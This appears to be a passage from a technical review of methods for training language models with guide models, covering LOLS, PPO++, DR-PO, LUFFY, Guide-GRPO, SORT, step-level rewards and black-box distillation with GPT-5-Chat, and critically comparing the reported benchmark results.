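Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, had already tried to combine the strengths of both approaches. In their algorithm, LOLS (locally optimal learning to search), the student always writes the opening. At each step the trainer tries every possible action, and for each one either the guide or the student finishes. The guide does so with probability β. The result satisfies

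β · (J(π) − J(g)) + (1 − β) · Σₜ (J(π) − Jₜ(π)) ≤ Tδ.

J is the average loss, so lower is better, and π is the average of all the students produced during training. Jₜ(π) is the lowest loss that π could reach by changing how it makes decision t while keeping its other decisions the same. δ is the remaining learning error. If the guide is good, the student comes close to it and has little to gain from changing any single decision. If the guide is poor, the student may still gain from such a change, but only when it has already beaten the guide by a wide margin.

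The 2015 tests covered every combination of opening and completion. One task was parsing, in which a program works out a sentence's grammatical structure by choosing one of three actions at each step. The table gives the percentage of words the student attached to the right parent word. The optimal guide used the correct answers to choose the best action in every state, the suboptimal guide chose good actions only when they were obvious, and the bad guide chose any legal action.

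| Opening | Completion | Optimal guide | Suboptimal guide | Bad guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Guide | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Guide | Student | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Student | Guide | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Student | Guide or student, half each | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Student | Student | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

Guide completions were the best choice with an optimal guide but a poor one with a bad guide. The mixture was close to the best with a good guide and clearly the best with the other two guides.

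Like the method in the second row, PPO++ combines guide openings with student completions. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that this combination can fail completely when the learner trains only on the single decision at which the guide's opening ends. If that decision leads somewhere unfamiliar, the completion passes through new states without producing any training examples from them. PPO++, by contrast, trains on the text that the student writes after the handover, so it learns from the states to which the student's own mistakes lead. It also leaves some of the openings to the student.

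Chang, Brantley and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness in LOLS. The guide's completions and the student's can favour different next steps, and averaging them may then favour neither. Suppose the student in the worked case always picks the good ending after A, but still opens with A and B equally often. Its own advantage is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, while the guide's is −0.06 for A and +0.14 for B. Each opening gets a sum of +0.04, so with equal weights, training does not push the student towards the better one. More training data would not remove the conflict.

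D²LOLS avoids the conflict by using the two signals at different times. The student learns from guide completions until round α and from its own completions afterwards. In the worked example, the student would first learn to open with B and get 0.8. PPO++ would then place the student after A often enough for it to discover the ending worth 1.0.

### The experiments in the first version

Version 1 of the 2023 paper tested the algorithms on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 received up to 64 tokens of a film review from IMDB and continued it with 48 tokens. The reward was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how positive the continuation was. The guide, which was GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews, scored only 0.552, compared with 0.484 for the untrained student.

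Ordinary PPO reached 0.737, averaged over five runs. With the same training settings, AggreVaTeD reached 0.788, PPO++ and a PPO-based LOLS each reached 0.887, and D²LOLS reached 0.896. All four guided methods beat both unguided PPO and the guide, which was much worse than PPO. D²LOLS produced slightly less fluent text than PPO. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, was 37.3, compared with 34.1 for PPO.

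The second task was CommonGen, in which a model called T5 writes a sentence that uses several given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". The reward, SPIDEr, measures similarity to human sentences. Supervised fine-tuning scored 1.752, PPO 1.872, PPO++ 1.873, AggreVaTeD 1.825 and D²LOLS 1.959. When supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning, the gap was narrower, with PPO at 1.974 and D²LOLS at 2.020. Each score comes from a single run, so only D²LOLS's lead in the first comparison looks large enough to take seriously.

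Another test on IMDB varied the amount of guidance. PPO++ scored 0.887 when the guide wrote 20% of the openings, 0.854 at 50% and 0.821 at 80%. AggreVaTeD improved from 0.718 to 0.788 as its β rose from 0.2 to 0.8. The main text of version 1 describes 0.8 as heavy interaction with the guide, but the algorithm in the appendix uses β for the student's share of the openings. If the appendix is correct, both methods worked best when the student wrote most of the openings. In AggreVaTeD, the guide still wrote every completion, roughly 2,700 in a full run as estimated from the training settings.

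D²LOLS scored 0.896 when the first 20 of 100 rounds used AggreVaTeD, 0.886 when the first 50 did and 0.803 when the first 80 did. Some training with guide completions still helped, as ordinary PPO scored 0.863 after starting with AggreVaTeD, compared with 0.767 after supervised fine-tuning. These results fit the worked case, where guide completions quickly take the student a little above the guide and then stop helping.

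Chang, Brantley and colleagues also sorted the prompts by difficulty. They counted an IMDB prompt as hard if its text was negative, and a CommonGen prompt as hard if it had more concepts that were missing from the training data. AggreVaTeD, LOLS and D²LOLS lost less quality on hard prompts than supervised fine-tuning did, and D²LOLS lost the least.

### GPT-3 as the guide

The best-known result in version 1 came from replacing the fine-tuned GPT-2 guide with GPT-3, which the researchers could query only for text. GPT-3 scored 0.77 on the IMDB task without training for it. The table compares the students' scores with those from the main experiment.

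| Method | Fine-tuned GPT-2 as guide (five runs) | GPT-3 as guide (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| The guide itself | 0.552 | 0.77 |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| PPO++ | 0.887 | 0.867 |
| LOLS | 0.887 | 0.867 |
| D²LOLS | 0.896 | 0.879 |

Three of the four GPT-2 students outscored GPT-3. The fourth, trained with AggreVaTeD, scored 0.009 lower, though the paper's text says that all four matched or beat GPT-3. A difference that small in a single run means little either way.

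Every method did slightly worse with GPT-3 than with the far weaker guide. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they do not show that GPT-3 was a worse guide, only that its higher score brought no visible benefit. This is less surprising for PPO++, because its guarantee depends on the range of openings and not on how well the guide finishes the text. But AggreVaTeD should have gained from better completions if the student could make use of them.

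The students also had an advantage over GPT-3, because they trained on about 128,000 tokens of their task's text with feedback from the same classifier that later scored them. GPT-3 had received no such feedback. Even an unguided GPT-2 trained with PPO came within 0.033 of GPT-3's score. The result shows that text from a closed model is enough to run these algorithms, and that a small student can outscore its guide on one narrow measure. It is weak evidence that the guide's strength contributed much to the students' scores.

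### The revised version

In the revised version, the guide is now the fine-tuned model from which the student starts, with nucleus sampling used to improve the text it writes. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, which avoids the unlikely tokens that often derail a text. The main text no longer reports any experiment with GPT-3.

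On IMDB, the advantage of guidance disappeared. PPO alone and PPO++ both scored 0.97, far above PPO's earlier 0.737. One reason may be a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, which leaves the student freer to raise its classifier score. Version 1 lists a coefficient of 0.1 for this penalty, and the revision lists a value of 0.001 that appears to play the same role. Scores this close to the maximum of 1 leave little room to compare good methods. GPT-2 also passed GPT-3's score of 0.77 on this task without any guidance.

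The revision's evidence for guidance comes from CommonGen and TL;DR, a new summarising task. In TL;DR, the student was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and it summarised Reddit posts. Training changed only a small set of added weights. The reward came from a learned model that agreed with human preferences between summaries 70% of the time. Another model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, judged the students' summaries against human ones. Chang, Brantley and colleagues tested PPO++ with the guide writing 60% of the openings and AggreVaTeD with the student writing all of them. They reported improvements over supervised fine-tuning and PPO on several measures besides the reward.

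The printed examples show errors that these measures can miss. In one post, a man writes that his wife's friend Julie seems to be stealing money from the couple. The PPO++ summary says the wife has no other close friends in town, but the post says this about Julie. The AggreVaTeD summary says the couple lost 120 dollars in two weeks, a figure that does not appear in the post. Both summaries read smoothly enough for a judge reading quickly to accept them, though a few examples cannot establish how common such errors were.

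### Starting from stored text

A developer can get openings without calling the guide during training. Chang, Zhan and colleagues proposed dataset reset policy optimization (DR-PO), which takes a random text from an existing collection, cuts it at a random point and lets the student continue from there. The student's completion receives the reward, and everything else works as in PPO. Their theory assumes the starting model wrote the stored texts, but the TL;DR experiments used human summaries. Answers bought once from a closed guide would serve the same purpose.

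They tested the method on TL;DR with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the students' summaries with human ones for 600 posts. They ran each method three times.

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52.6% |
| PPO | 62.3% |
| DR-PO | 70.2% |

Direct preference optimization, a common alternative to reinforcement learning, trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DR-PO's lead over PPO is several times the variation between runs. The two methods moved almost equally far from the starting model (KL divergence of 16.8 and 16.3), so that distance does not explain the lead. Their outputs also overlapped about equally with the wording of the human summaries, so the student was not simply memorising the text it started from.

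Another experiment varied the share of completions that began with the opening of a human summary. GPT-4 preferred the student's summary in 60.7% of cases at a share of zero, which is ordinary PPO, and in 61.7%, 66.5%, 64.3% and 68.5% at shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The trend is upward but rests on one run per setting. PPO++ showed the opposite trend on IMDB, scoring lower with more guide openings, but those openings came from a model that scored 0.552 rather than from people. Cutting the human summaries at random points also gives the student some very short openings, from which it has to write nearly the whole summary.

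The DR-PO student's improvement carried over, without further training, to summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 preferred the student's summaries to the human ones in 12.0% of cases, compared with 8.5% for PPO and 10.5% for a model fine-tuned on that news collection. In a separate test on conversations that ask for helpful and harmless answers, DR-PO beat PPO at all three model sizes, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are the most solid results for learning from openings the student did not write, although humans wrote them rather than a stronger model, and none of the tasks involved long reasoning.

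### Using completions as a reward for each step

Later work on mathematics returned to AggreVaTe's idea of having another model finish from the student's states. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) scores each step of a student's solution by how much it changes the chance that another model, called the prover, reaches the right answer. This change is the prover's advantage, A^μ. A separate network learns to predict it, so that the prover does not have to complete every solution during training.

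Setlur and colleagues update the student using Q^π + αA^μ, where Q^π is the student's own action value, A^μ is the prover's advantage, and α sets the prover's weight. They explain that following the prover's advantage alone would mainly teach the student to match the prover, and they wanted the student to surpass it. In the worked case, the Q^π term allows the student to discover the 1.0 ending. The sum resembles the LOLS mixture, but the outcome reward keeps its full weight.

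With Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the step rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as training on the final answer alone, and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier automatic step rewards had added only 1 or 2%. Part of the difference comes from scoring how much each step changes the chance of success. The earlier methods mostly scored the chance itself, so a useless step scored high if it followed a good one.

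*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to reward changes in value. It proves that summing any policy's advantages over a whole text gives a reward with the same optimal policy as the original reward. Summing action values doesn't guarantee this. In the worked case, the guide's advantages add up to −0.06 + 0.40 = 0.34 on the path through A to the good ending and 0.14 on the path through B, so the better path earns more. The guide's action values add up to 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 through A and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 through B, so the student gets no extra reward for the better answer.

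AggreVaTeD stops at 0.8 in the same example because it scores each step separately and rejects A for its advantage of −0.06. A student that maximises the total over the text would accept that small loss to gain the +0.40 that follows. The limit therefore comes from how AggreVaTeD uses the guide's advantages, and a trainer with the same completions could avoid it by rewarding the sum of the advantages. The student would then have to discover the later gain by trial and error, which is the hard part that AggreVaTeD was designed to spare it.

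A very capable finisher gives little information about which steps help. If it can solve the problem from anywhere, it succeeds after both a good step and a pointless one, so the advantage of each is close to zero. A very weak finisher fails after both, so their advantages are again close to zero. Setlur and colleagues found good finishers between these extremes, including policies that take the student's best answer out of K attempts.

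Suppose that the student has a 10% chance of success after a good step and a 2% chance after a bad one, a difference of 8 percentage points. With eight attempts, the chances of at least one success rise to 57% and 15%, and the difference to 42 points. With 200 attempts, the chances are almost 100% and 98%, and the difference falls to 2 points. Setlur and colleagues also showed, in theory and in experiments, that a prover weaker than the student can help if it can distinguish the student's good steps from its bad ones. GPT-3's failure to improve on a weak guide in the 2023 experiment would be consistent with this, but a continuation of a film review has no clear right and wrong steps, and nobody has tested the explanation there.

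Finding a suitable finisher is harder in practice. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examines a task on which the student never succeeds. The student's own completions all fail, so they give no information about any step. Another model's completions are informative only if some of them succeed, and the choice of model still matters. The researchers tried several such models, called provers, and attributed the disappointing results to poor alignment between the prover and the student, meaning that the steps from which the prover did well were of little use to the student.

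### Moving the handover during training

The 2023 algorithms fix the share of guide openings in advance. A student may need long openings early in training, when it can do little by itself, but should be able to do without them by the end. *MOER* (2026) describes a schedule that shows the student an expert's entire reasoning for the first 50 training steps, then progressively less of it. Completions from expert openings were more accurate than the student's unaided answers throughout, but the gap steadily narrowed. The researchers interpret this as the student absorbing the reasoning in the openings. Some of the narrowing would have occurred anyway, because shorter openings give the student less help.

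In *PIVOT* (2026), the student starts the text, the guide writes a limited stretch in the middle, and the student finishes. The trainer mixes these texts with others that the student wrote alone and gives all of them a verifiable reward. An additional loss on the guide's tokens teaches the student to write such a stretch itself. The researchers report that students learned more effectively from guide-written text with this loss than without it.

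The extra loss addresses a problem with every method in which the guide writes the opening. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) warns that the student may learn to continue from the guide's states without learning to reach them from the original prompt. In the worked case, a student that always started after A would learn to write good endings but never learn to open with A. To guard against this, PPO++ has the student write some of the openings, and PIVOT includes texts written without the guide's help.

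*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) moves the handover in the opposite direction from MOER. The student acts first and the guide takes over, as in AggreVaTe, and the student's part grows during training, so the states in the training data increasingly resemble those the student will meet on its own. Unlike in AggreVaTe, the student learns by supervised fine-tuning on the actions the guide recommends in each state. The loss does not include the result of the guide's completion, so the student gets no signal that some mistakes are worse than others, which AggreVaTe was invented to provide.

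## Adding the guide's solutions when the student earns no reward

A student trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero. This happens often with hard problems. A student that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of failing eight times in a row.

Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance*, counted how many problems in each batch of 128 a student failed on every attempt. Early in training, Llama-3.2-3B failed nearly 80 per batch, Qwen2.5-7B about 30 and the stronger Qwen3-4B fewer than 10. These numbers fell as training went on, but even the strongest student still could not solve some problems. A trainer can drop these problems and sample others, but *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that this cannot produce a correct attempt at the problems the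 student always fails.

When all eight of the student's attempts fail, the trainer can add one correct solution from the guide. With a score of 1 for the guide's solution and 0 for each failed attempt, the nine scores have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.314. The guide's solution then has an advantage of (1 − 0.11) / 0.314, or about 2.83, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.35. Training therefore makes the guide's solution more likely and the failed attempts less likely.

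### Mixing guide solutions into the group

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. In this method, every group contains one solution from the guide, DeepSeek-R1, and seven from the student. The researchers removed the guide's wrong solutions beforehand, so the guide's solution always earns a reward of 1.

LUFFY calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. When the student's seven attempts all fail, the guide's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. When six of the seven succeed, the guide's advantage is only 0.125. The student therefore copies the guide mainly on problems it cannot yet solve.

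The guide's text needs a correction because the student did not write it. Suppose that in some state the guide writes a certain token 80% of the time and the student writes it 20% of the time. The token appears four times as often in the guide's solutions as it would in the student's, so it should get a quarter of the weight. The general formula for this importance weight is

w = π(a | s) / πᵍ(a | s).

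The denominator of the weight is the guide's probability for the token, which a closed guide does not return. An open guide may split text into different tokens from the student's, so the two models' probabilities may not line up. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1, as if the guide had been certain of every token. In the example, this changes the weight from 0.25 to 0.2. The error is larger where the guide was unsure. If both models give a token a probability of 0.1, its weight should be 1 but becomes 0.1.

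This shortcut also makes it hard to learn unfamiliar steps. The push towards a guide token is now proportional to π(1 − π), which is close to zero when the student gives the token a low probability, so training mostly reinforces the parts of the guide's solution that the student might have written anyway. Yan and colleagues counter this with policy shaping, which replaces w with w / (w + 0.1). The table shows the resulting push on the student's raw score for the guide's token, assuming an advantage of 1.

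| Student's probability for the token | Without shaping | With shaping | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.100 |

Shaping shifts the emphasis towards unlikely tokens. Its updates are still far milder than those of supervised fine-tuning, which makes the largest updates on tokens to which the student gives almost no probability.

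### What LUFFY gained

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general reasoning.

| Method | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the guide's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
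| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The paper's main reported gain of 6.4 points is over earlier published models, which were trained on different data. Compared with reinforcement learning on the same data, LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher in mathematics but only 0.5 higher on the other tests. On those other tests, LUFFY beat both forms of imitation by more than 10 points, but reinforcement learning alone beat them by nearly as much. LUFFY also used 41% less computing time than supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, partly because the fine-tuned students wrote much longer answers.

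With guide solutions added to the group but no shaping, the student scored 44.4 in mathematics, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. Shaping raised this to 47.8, and removing PPO's limit on the size of updates raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped a student that had no guide.

The benefit of adding the guide's solutions was clearest with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker student. On a set of harder problems, its training reward collapsed to zero under plain reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY.

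Later results were less favourable. Duc and colleagues reran LUFFY on 15,000 problems with three students, as a comparison for their own method. LUFFY scored 7.2 points below GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B, 5.7 points below it on Qwen3-4B and 0.6 points above it on Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama and Qwen3 students ended up worse than before training. One possible reason is that LUFFY adds the guide's text to every group, including those for problems that the student can already solve in its own way.

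Both teams tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same six mathematics tests. Their scores for LUFFY were similar, 40.7 and 41.7, but their scores for plain reinforcement learning were very different, 35.2 and 41.1. Much of LUFFY's apparent gain on this student therefore seems to depend on how well each team set up the plain reinforcement learning baseline.

### Giving hints only after failure

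A guide can also help the student write a correct solution itself. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o read each problem and a human solution, then wrote a short list of hints. In one problem, the student must work out how much fence three sides of a square playground need, given the playground's area. The first hint is to think about how a square's area relates to its side length.

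The method, Guide-GRPO, first lets the student make k attempts without help. The student makes k more, with the hints in the prompt, only if all of the first k fail. Any correct solution among the hinted attempts has a positive advantage.

At test time there are no hints, so the update has to make the solution more likely without them. For problem q and hint h, the importance weight of each token is

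w = π(a | q, text so far) / π_old(a | q, h, text so far).

The denominator is the token's probability when the student wrote it with the hint, and the numerator is its probability under the current student without the hint. A token with a probability of 0.6 with the hint and 0.06 without it gets a weight of 0.1. Both probabilities come from the student, so the method works with a closed guide and does not need LUFFY's shortcut.

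The weights are again smallest for the tokens that the student most needs to learn, so Nath and colleagues added shaping that adapts to each solution. They also had to remove PPO's limit on updates, because training with the limit broke down after about 50 steps. Leaving the hint out of the denominator also made training unstable.

The table shows average results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven mathematics tests.

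| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human solutions | 40.4 | 53.8 |
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.1 |
| Guide-GRPO, hints after total failure | 51.0 | 70.2 |
| Guide-GRPO, hints always | 41.0 | 60.0 |

A student that always had hints did much worse than one that never had them, presumably because it came to depend on them. Giving hints whenever fewer than 25% of attempts succeeded worked almost as well as giving them only when every attempt failed. Nath and colleagues also try to prove that hints should be given only when every attempt fails, but the last step of the proof has a sign error, so the experiment is better evidence.

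With a 32-billion-parameter student and longer answers, Guide-GRPO reached a pass@1 of 56.3%, compared with 52.9% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter student and the same longer answers, the scores were 49.6% and 49.3%. Guide-GRPO also makes up to twice as many attempts at the problems the student fails, so some of its lead may come from the additional attempts. GPT-4o was given a worked solution, so these results do not show how well a guide would do on problems it had to solve itself.

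Nath and colleagues' analysis also suggests a limit to what hints can do. If p is the student's chance of solving a problem unaided, the additional improvement from one small update is roughly proportional to

p · (1 − p)^k · (average advantage of the hinted attempts).

The factor (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k unaided attempts fail. With eight attempts and a fixed advantage, the product is largest when p is about 11%, and it falls to zero as p approaches zero. By this estimate, hints help most with problems the student solves occasionally and least with those it would never solve.

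### Using a plan to choose what to copy

A full solution mixes the decisions that solve a problem with routine algebra and standard phrases. SORT, a method from Duc and colleagues, uses a plan to distinguish those decisions from the routine text. It leaves the GRPO groups unchanged. When all attempts at a problem fail, the trainer sets the problem aside with a known correct solution. Once it has collected enough of these solutions, the student trains on them separately.

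The student first extracts the key steps of the solution as a plan. It then computes the probability of each token in the solution twice, once given only the problem (p₁) and once given the plan as well (p₂). The loss for the token is

−√(p₁ · p₂) · log p₁,

where training treats the square root as a fixed weight. Suppose the solution turns on a choice to split the problem into cases, and that the plan raises the probability of the token that begins this step from 0.04 to 0.64. Its weight is then 0.16. Without the plan the weight would be 0.04, and the student would learn much less from that token. A routine token with a probability of 0.9 in both cases keeps a weight of 0.9, but it has little left to teach.

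In this method, the student produces the plan but never sees it while attempting a problem. A closed guide could supply the correct solution. The table compares average accuracy in percent on the six mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | GRPO | SORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

The gain over GRPO was smallest for the student that failed least often. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure without the plan scored 41.6, so most of the improvement came from choosing which tokens to emphasise. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the failed problems scored 42.2, but it lowered accuracy on two tests outside mathematics to 45.5, versus 50.1 for SORT. SORT took 55% longer to train than GRPO.

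### Starting from part of a solution

Giving the student the beginning of a solution can also produce a correct attempt. This applies the guide openings from PPO++ to problems the student cannot solve alone. *Max Out GRPO Signal* reports that success rises almost steadily with the length of the opening, from almost none of the problems solved without an opening to almost all of them with a long enough one.

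Openings of intermediate length are the useful ones. If an opening raises the student's chance of answering correctly to 50%, eight attempts will all get the same score less than 1% of the time. If it raises the chance to 99%, all eight will nearly always be correct, so the advantages will again be zero.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* therefore adapts the length of the opening. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with the same amount of computation as plain GRPO and tested it without openings. Because the student had less text to write, it went through the training problems about 2.1 times, compared with once for GRPO. The comparison doesn't count the computation used for each model's initial calibration.

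*POPE* (2026) puts a short opening from a correct solution in the prompt and instructs the student to continue from it. The opening is just long enough for the student to succeed once. Only half of the training problems come with an opening, which addresses the worry that a student might learn to continue from good states but never to reach them. The researchers found that students gradually learned to solve hard problems without the opening, even where standard reinforcement learning had failed.

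*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also trains only on hard problems and reports gains on both easy and hard ones. Its method still worked when the openings came from a different model family, which matters to a developer whose guide is a closed model.

### Eight tokens from a weaker model

In most of these studies, the guide is either much stronger than the student or has access to a correct solution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes 8 Tokens*, tried a helper weaker than the student. The student, Qwen3-4B, solved 58.3% of 1,763 test problems, while the helper, Gemma-3-4B, solved 40.7%.

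Wang and colleagues first looked at problems that the student had failed in four attempts. With eight attempts, the student solved 18.1% of them. It solved 23.2% when Gemma wrote eight tokens after the student's first 50 and the student then finished the solution. Gemma could not have contributed much mathematics in eight tokens. The researchers argue that the student's attempts tend to repeat the same wrong approach in different words, and that a few unfamiliar tokens can steer it to a different approach.

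During training, the student writes the first 50 tokens of a solution. The trainer then collects eight continuations of eight tokens each, two from the student and six from Gemma, and the student finishes each one twice. The average score of the two endings is the reward for that continuation's eight tokens, and the student is trained only on the continuation tokens. This resembles how AggreVaTeD learns from completions, except that here the student writes the completions, so the reward measures how useful the tokens are to the student.

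| Training method | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 58.3% |
| GRPO with the same number of samples | 62.3% |
| Short branches from the student only | 61.9% |
| Short branches from the student and Gemma | 64.2% |
| The same, without importance weights | 62.6% |

A second run with a different random seed scored 63.9%, and one with Mistral-7B as the helper scored 63.4%. Each training step was 3.55 times as fast as in GRPO. The speedup comes mainly from updating eight tokens instead of thousands, so it does not depend on the weak helper.

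These results suggest that a guide does not have to be better than the student at the task. It may be enough for the guide to sometimes take a step that the student would not have taken but can finish from. A strong guide might still work better, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

The importance weights also require the helper's token probabilities, which a closed model may withhold. Without the weights, the lead over GRPO was only 0.3 points. A black-box version would probably need another way to handle unfamiliar text.

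### New ability or better reliability

According to Nath and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning in general makes a model more reliable but does not give it new abilities. They found that it makes correct answers more frequent but narrows the range of problems that the model can solve in 256 attempts.

Nath and colleagues tested this view on unguided students with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the problems that a student could solve in one attempt only after training were ones it could already solve within 16 attempts before training. Students of every size also learned to solve some problems that they had failed 16 times, but this does not prove that those problems had been impossible for them. A student with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time.

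Guide-GRPO's pass@16 was 3.1 points higher than GRPO's on average across seven tests, so guidance helped the student solve more problems within 16 attempts, not just solve the same ones more consistently. But most of that lead comes from AIME 2025, a 30-problem test on which the guided student solved 14 problems and the unguided one solved 9. If every problem counts equally, rather than every test, the lead is 1.9 points.

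The evidence for LUFFY is less informative. Yan and colleagues measured pass@8 on two tests and found that students trained with LUFFY or plain reinforcement learning solved more problems when their answers were more random, while the fine-tuned student solved fewer. They did not include the student before training, so the results cannot show whether LUFFY enabled it to solve new problems. Duc and colleagues do not report pass@n for SORT; their scores are averages over 16 attempts, which measure reliability.

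Wang and colleagues tested the most attempts, up to 256 per AIME problem. With many attempts, students trained with GRPO or with eight-token branches both scored lower than the untrained student. The drop was much smaller with branches, so the helper protected abilities that training would otherwise have weakened, but it did not add to what the student could solve.

The best evidence for new ability comes from partial solutions. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, the guided student's lead on AIME 2025 grew from 18 percentage points at 8 attempts to 28 at 64. If training had only made the student more consistent, its lead should have shrunk with more attempts. Some of the growth could still come from the comparison models getting worse, since reinforcement learning can lower pass@n. However, the guided student also kept solving new training problems within 32 attempts after the other methods had largely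 stopped improving. The untrained student solved each of these problems less than 10% of the time, so it could already solve some of them.

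## Turning the guide's answers into a reward

Adding a guide's solutions to a GRPO group works when an automatic check can score the results, as in mathematics. Chat answers and summaries have no such check. For these tasks, the trainer can still reward the student's own attempts for resembling a closed guide's answers, or ask the guide to judge each attempt.

### Early judges

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) used GPT-3 to reward small game-playing agents. Each prompt described the task, the user's aim and what the agent had done, and GPT-3 answered whether the behaviour fitted the aim. The agent received a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a negotiation game, the user gave GPT-3 three example negotiations and explained whether each showed the intended style, such as stubbornness. GPT-3's answers were right 90% of the time. The trained agents negotiated in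 the intended style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward. In simpler two-player games, only 61% of GPT-3's answers were right, but 88% of the agents' choices were, because an agent needs to learn only one of several acceptable outcomes.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback applies the same idea to language models. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a large model compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on its preferences, and trained a small student on that reward. People preferred the student's summaries to those of a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% when humans supplied the preferences. With a judge no larger than the student, the figure was still 68%. In a test on helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the untrained student. People preferred the trained student to the baseline 66%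 of the time, so a model can recognise answers better than those it usually writes.

### Generative adversarial distillation

In November 2025, Microsoft Research introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. GAD's reward comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the guide's answers from the student's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score, D(x, y).

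For each prompt x, the student writes eight answers. The discriminator compares each answer y with the guide's stored answer yᵍ and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(D(x, yᵍ) − D(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the chance that one answer beats the other. If the guide's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 1, the guide's answer has a 73% chance of winning and the loss is 0.31. If the difference grows to 3, the chance rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05.

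The student's reward is the discriminator's score, D(x, y). The trainer cannot pass a gradient back through sampled words, so it updates the student with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The discriminator then learns from the new answers, and the cycle repeats. The guide answers each prompt once before training and is not queried again.

Both networks need a warm-up of one pass through the data, in which the student learns to copy the guide's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the guide's. Without the student's warm-up, the discriminator can separate the answers too easily. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with both warm-ups, 49.7 without its own, and 49.0 without the discriminator's, which is slightly below the 49.2 from plain imitation. A larger discriminator did not help, and the Microsoft team concluded that the two networks should be evenly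 matched.

### The GPT-5-Chat experiment

The guide was GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The students were five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. Training the largest took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. The table gives the scores GPT-4o assigned on 500 held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

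| Student | Before training | Imitation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also beat imitation for every student on three other sets of prompts. On one of them, Dolly, imitation lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. Human raters compared three GAD students with the same models before training and after imitation. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD more than 50% of the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

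### What a chat score can establish

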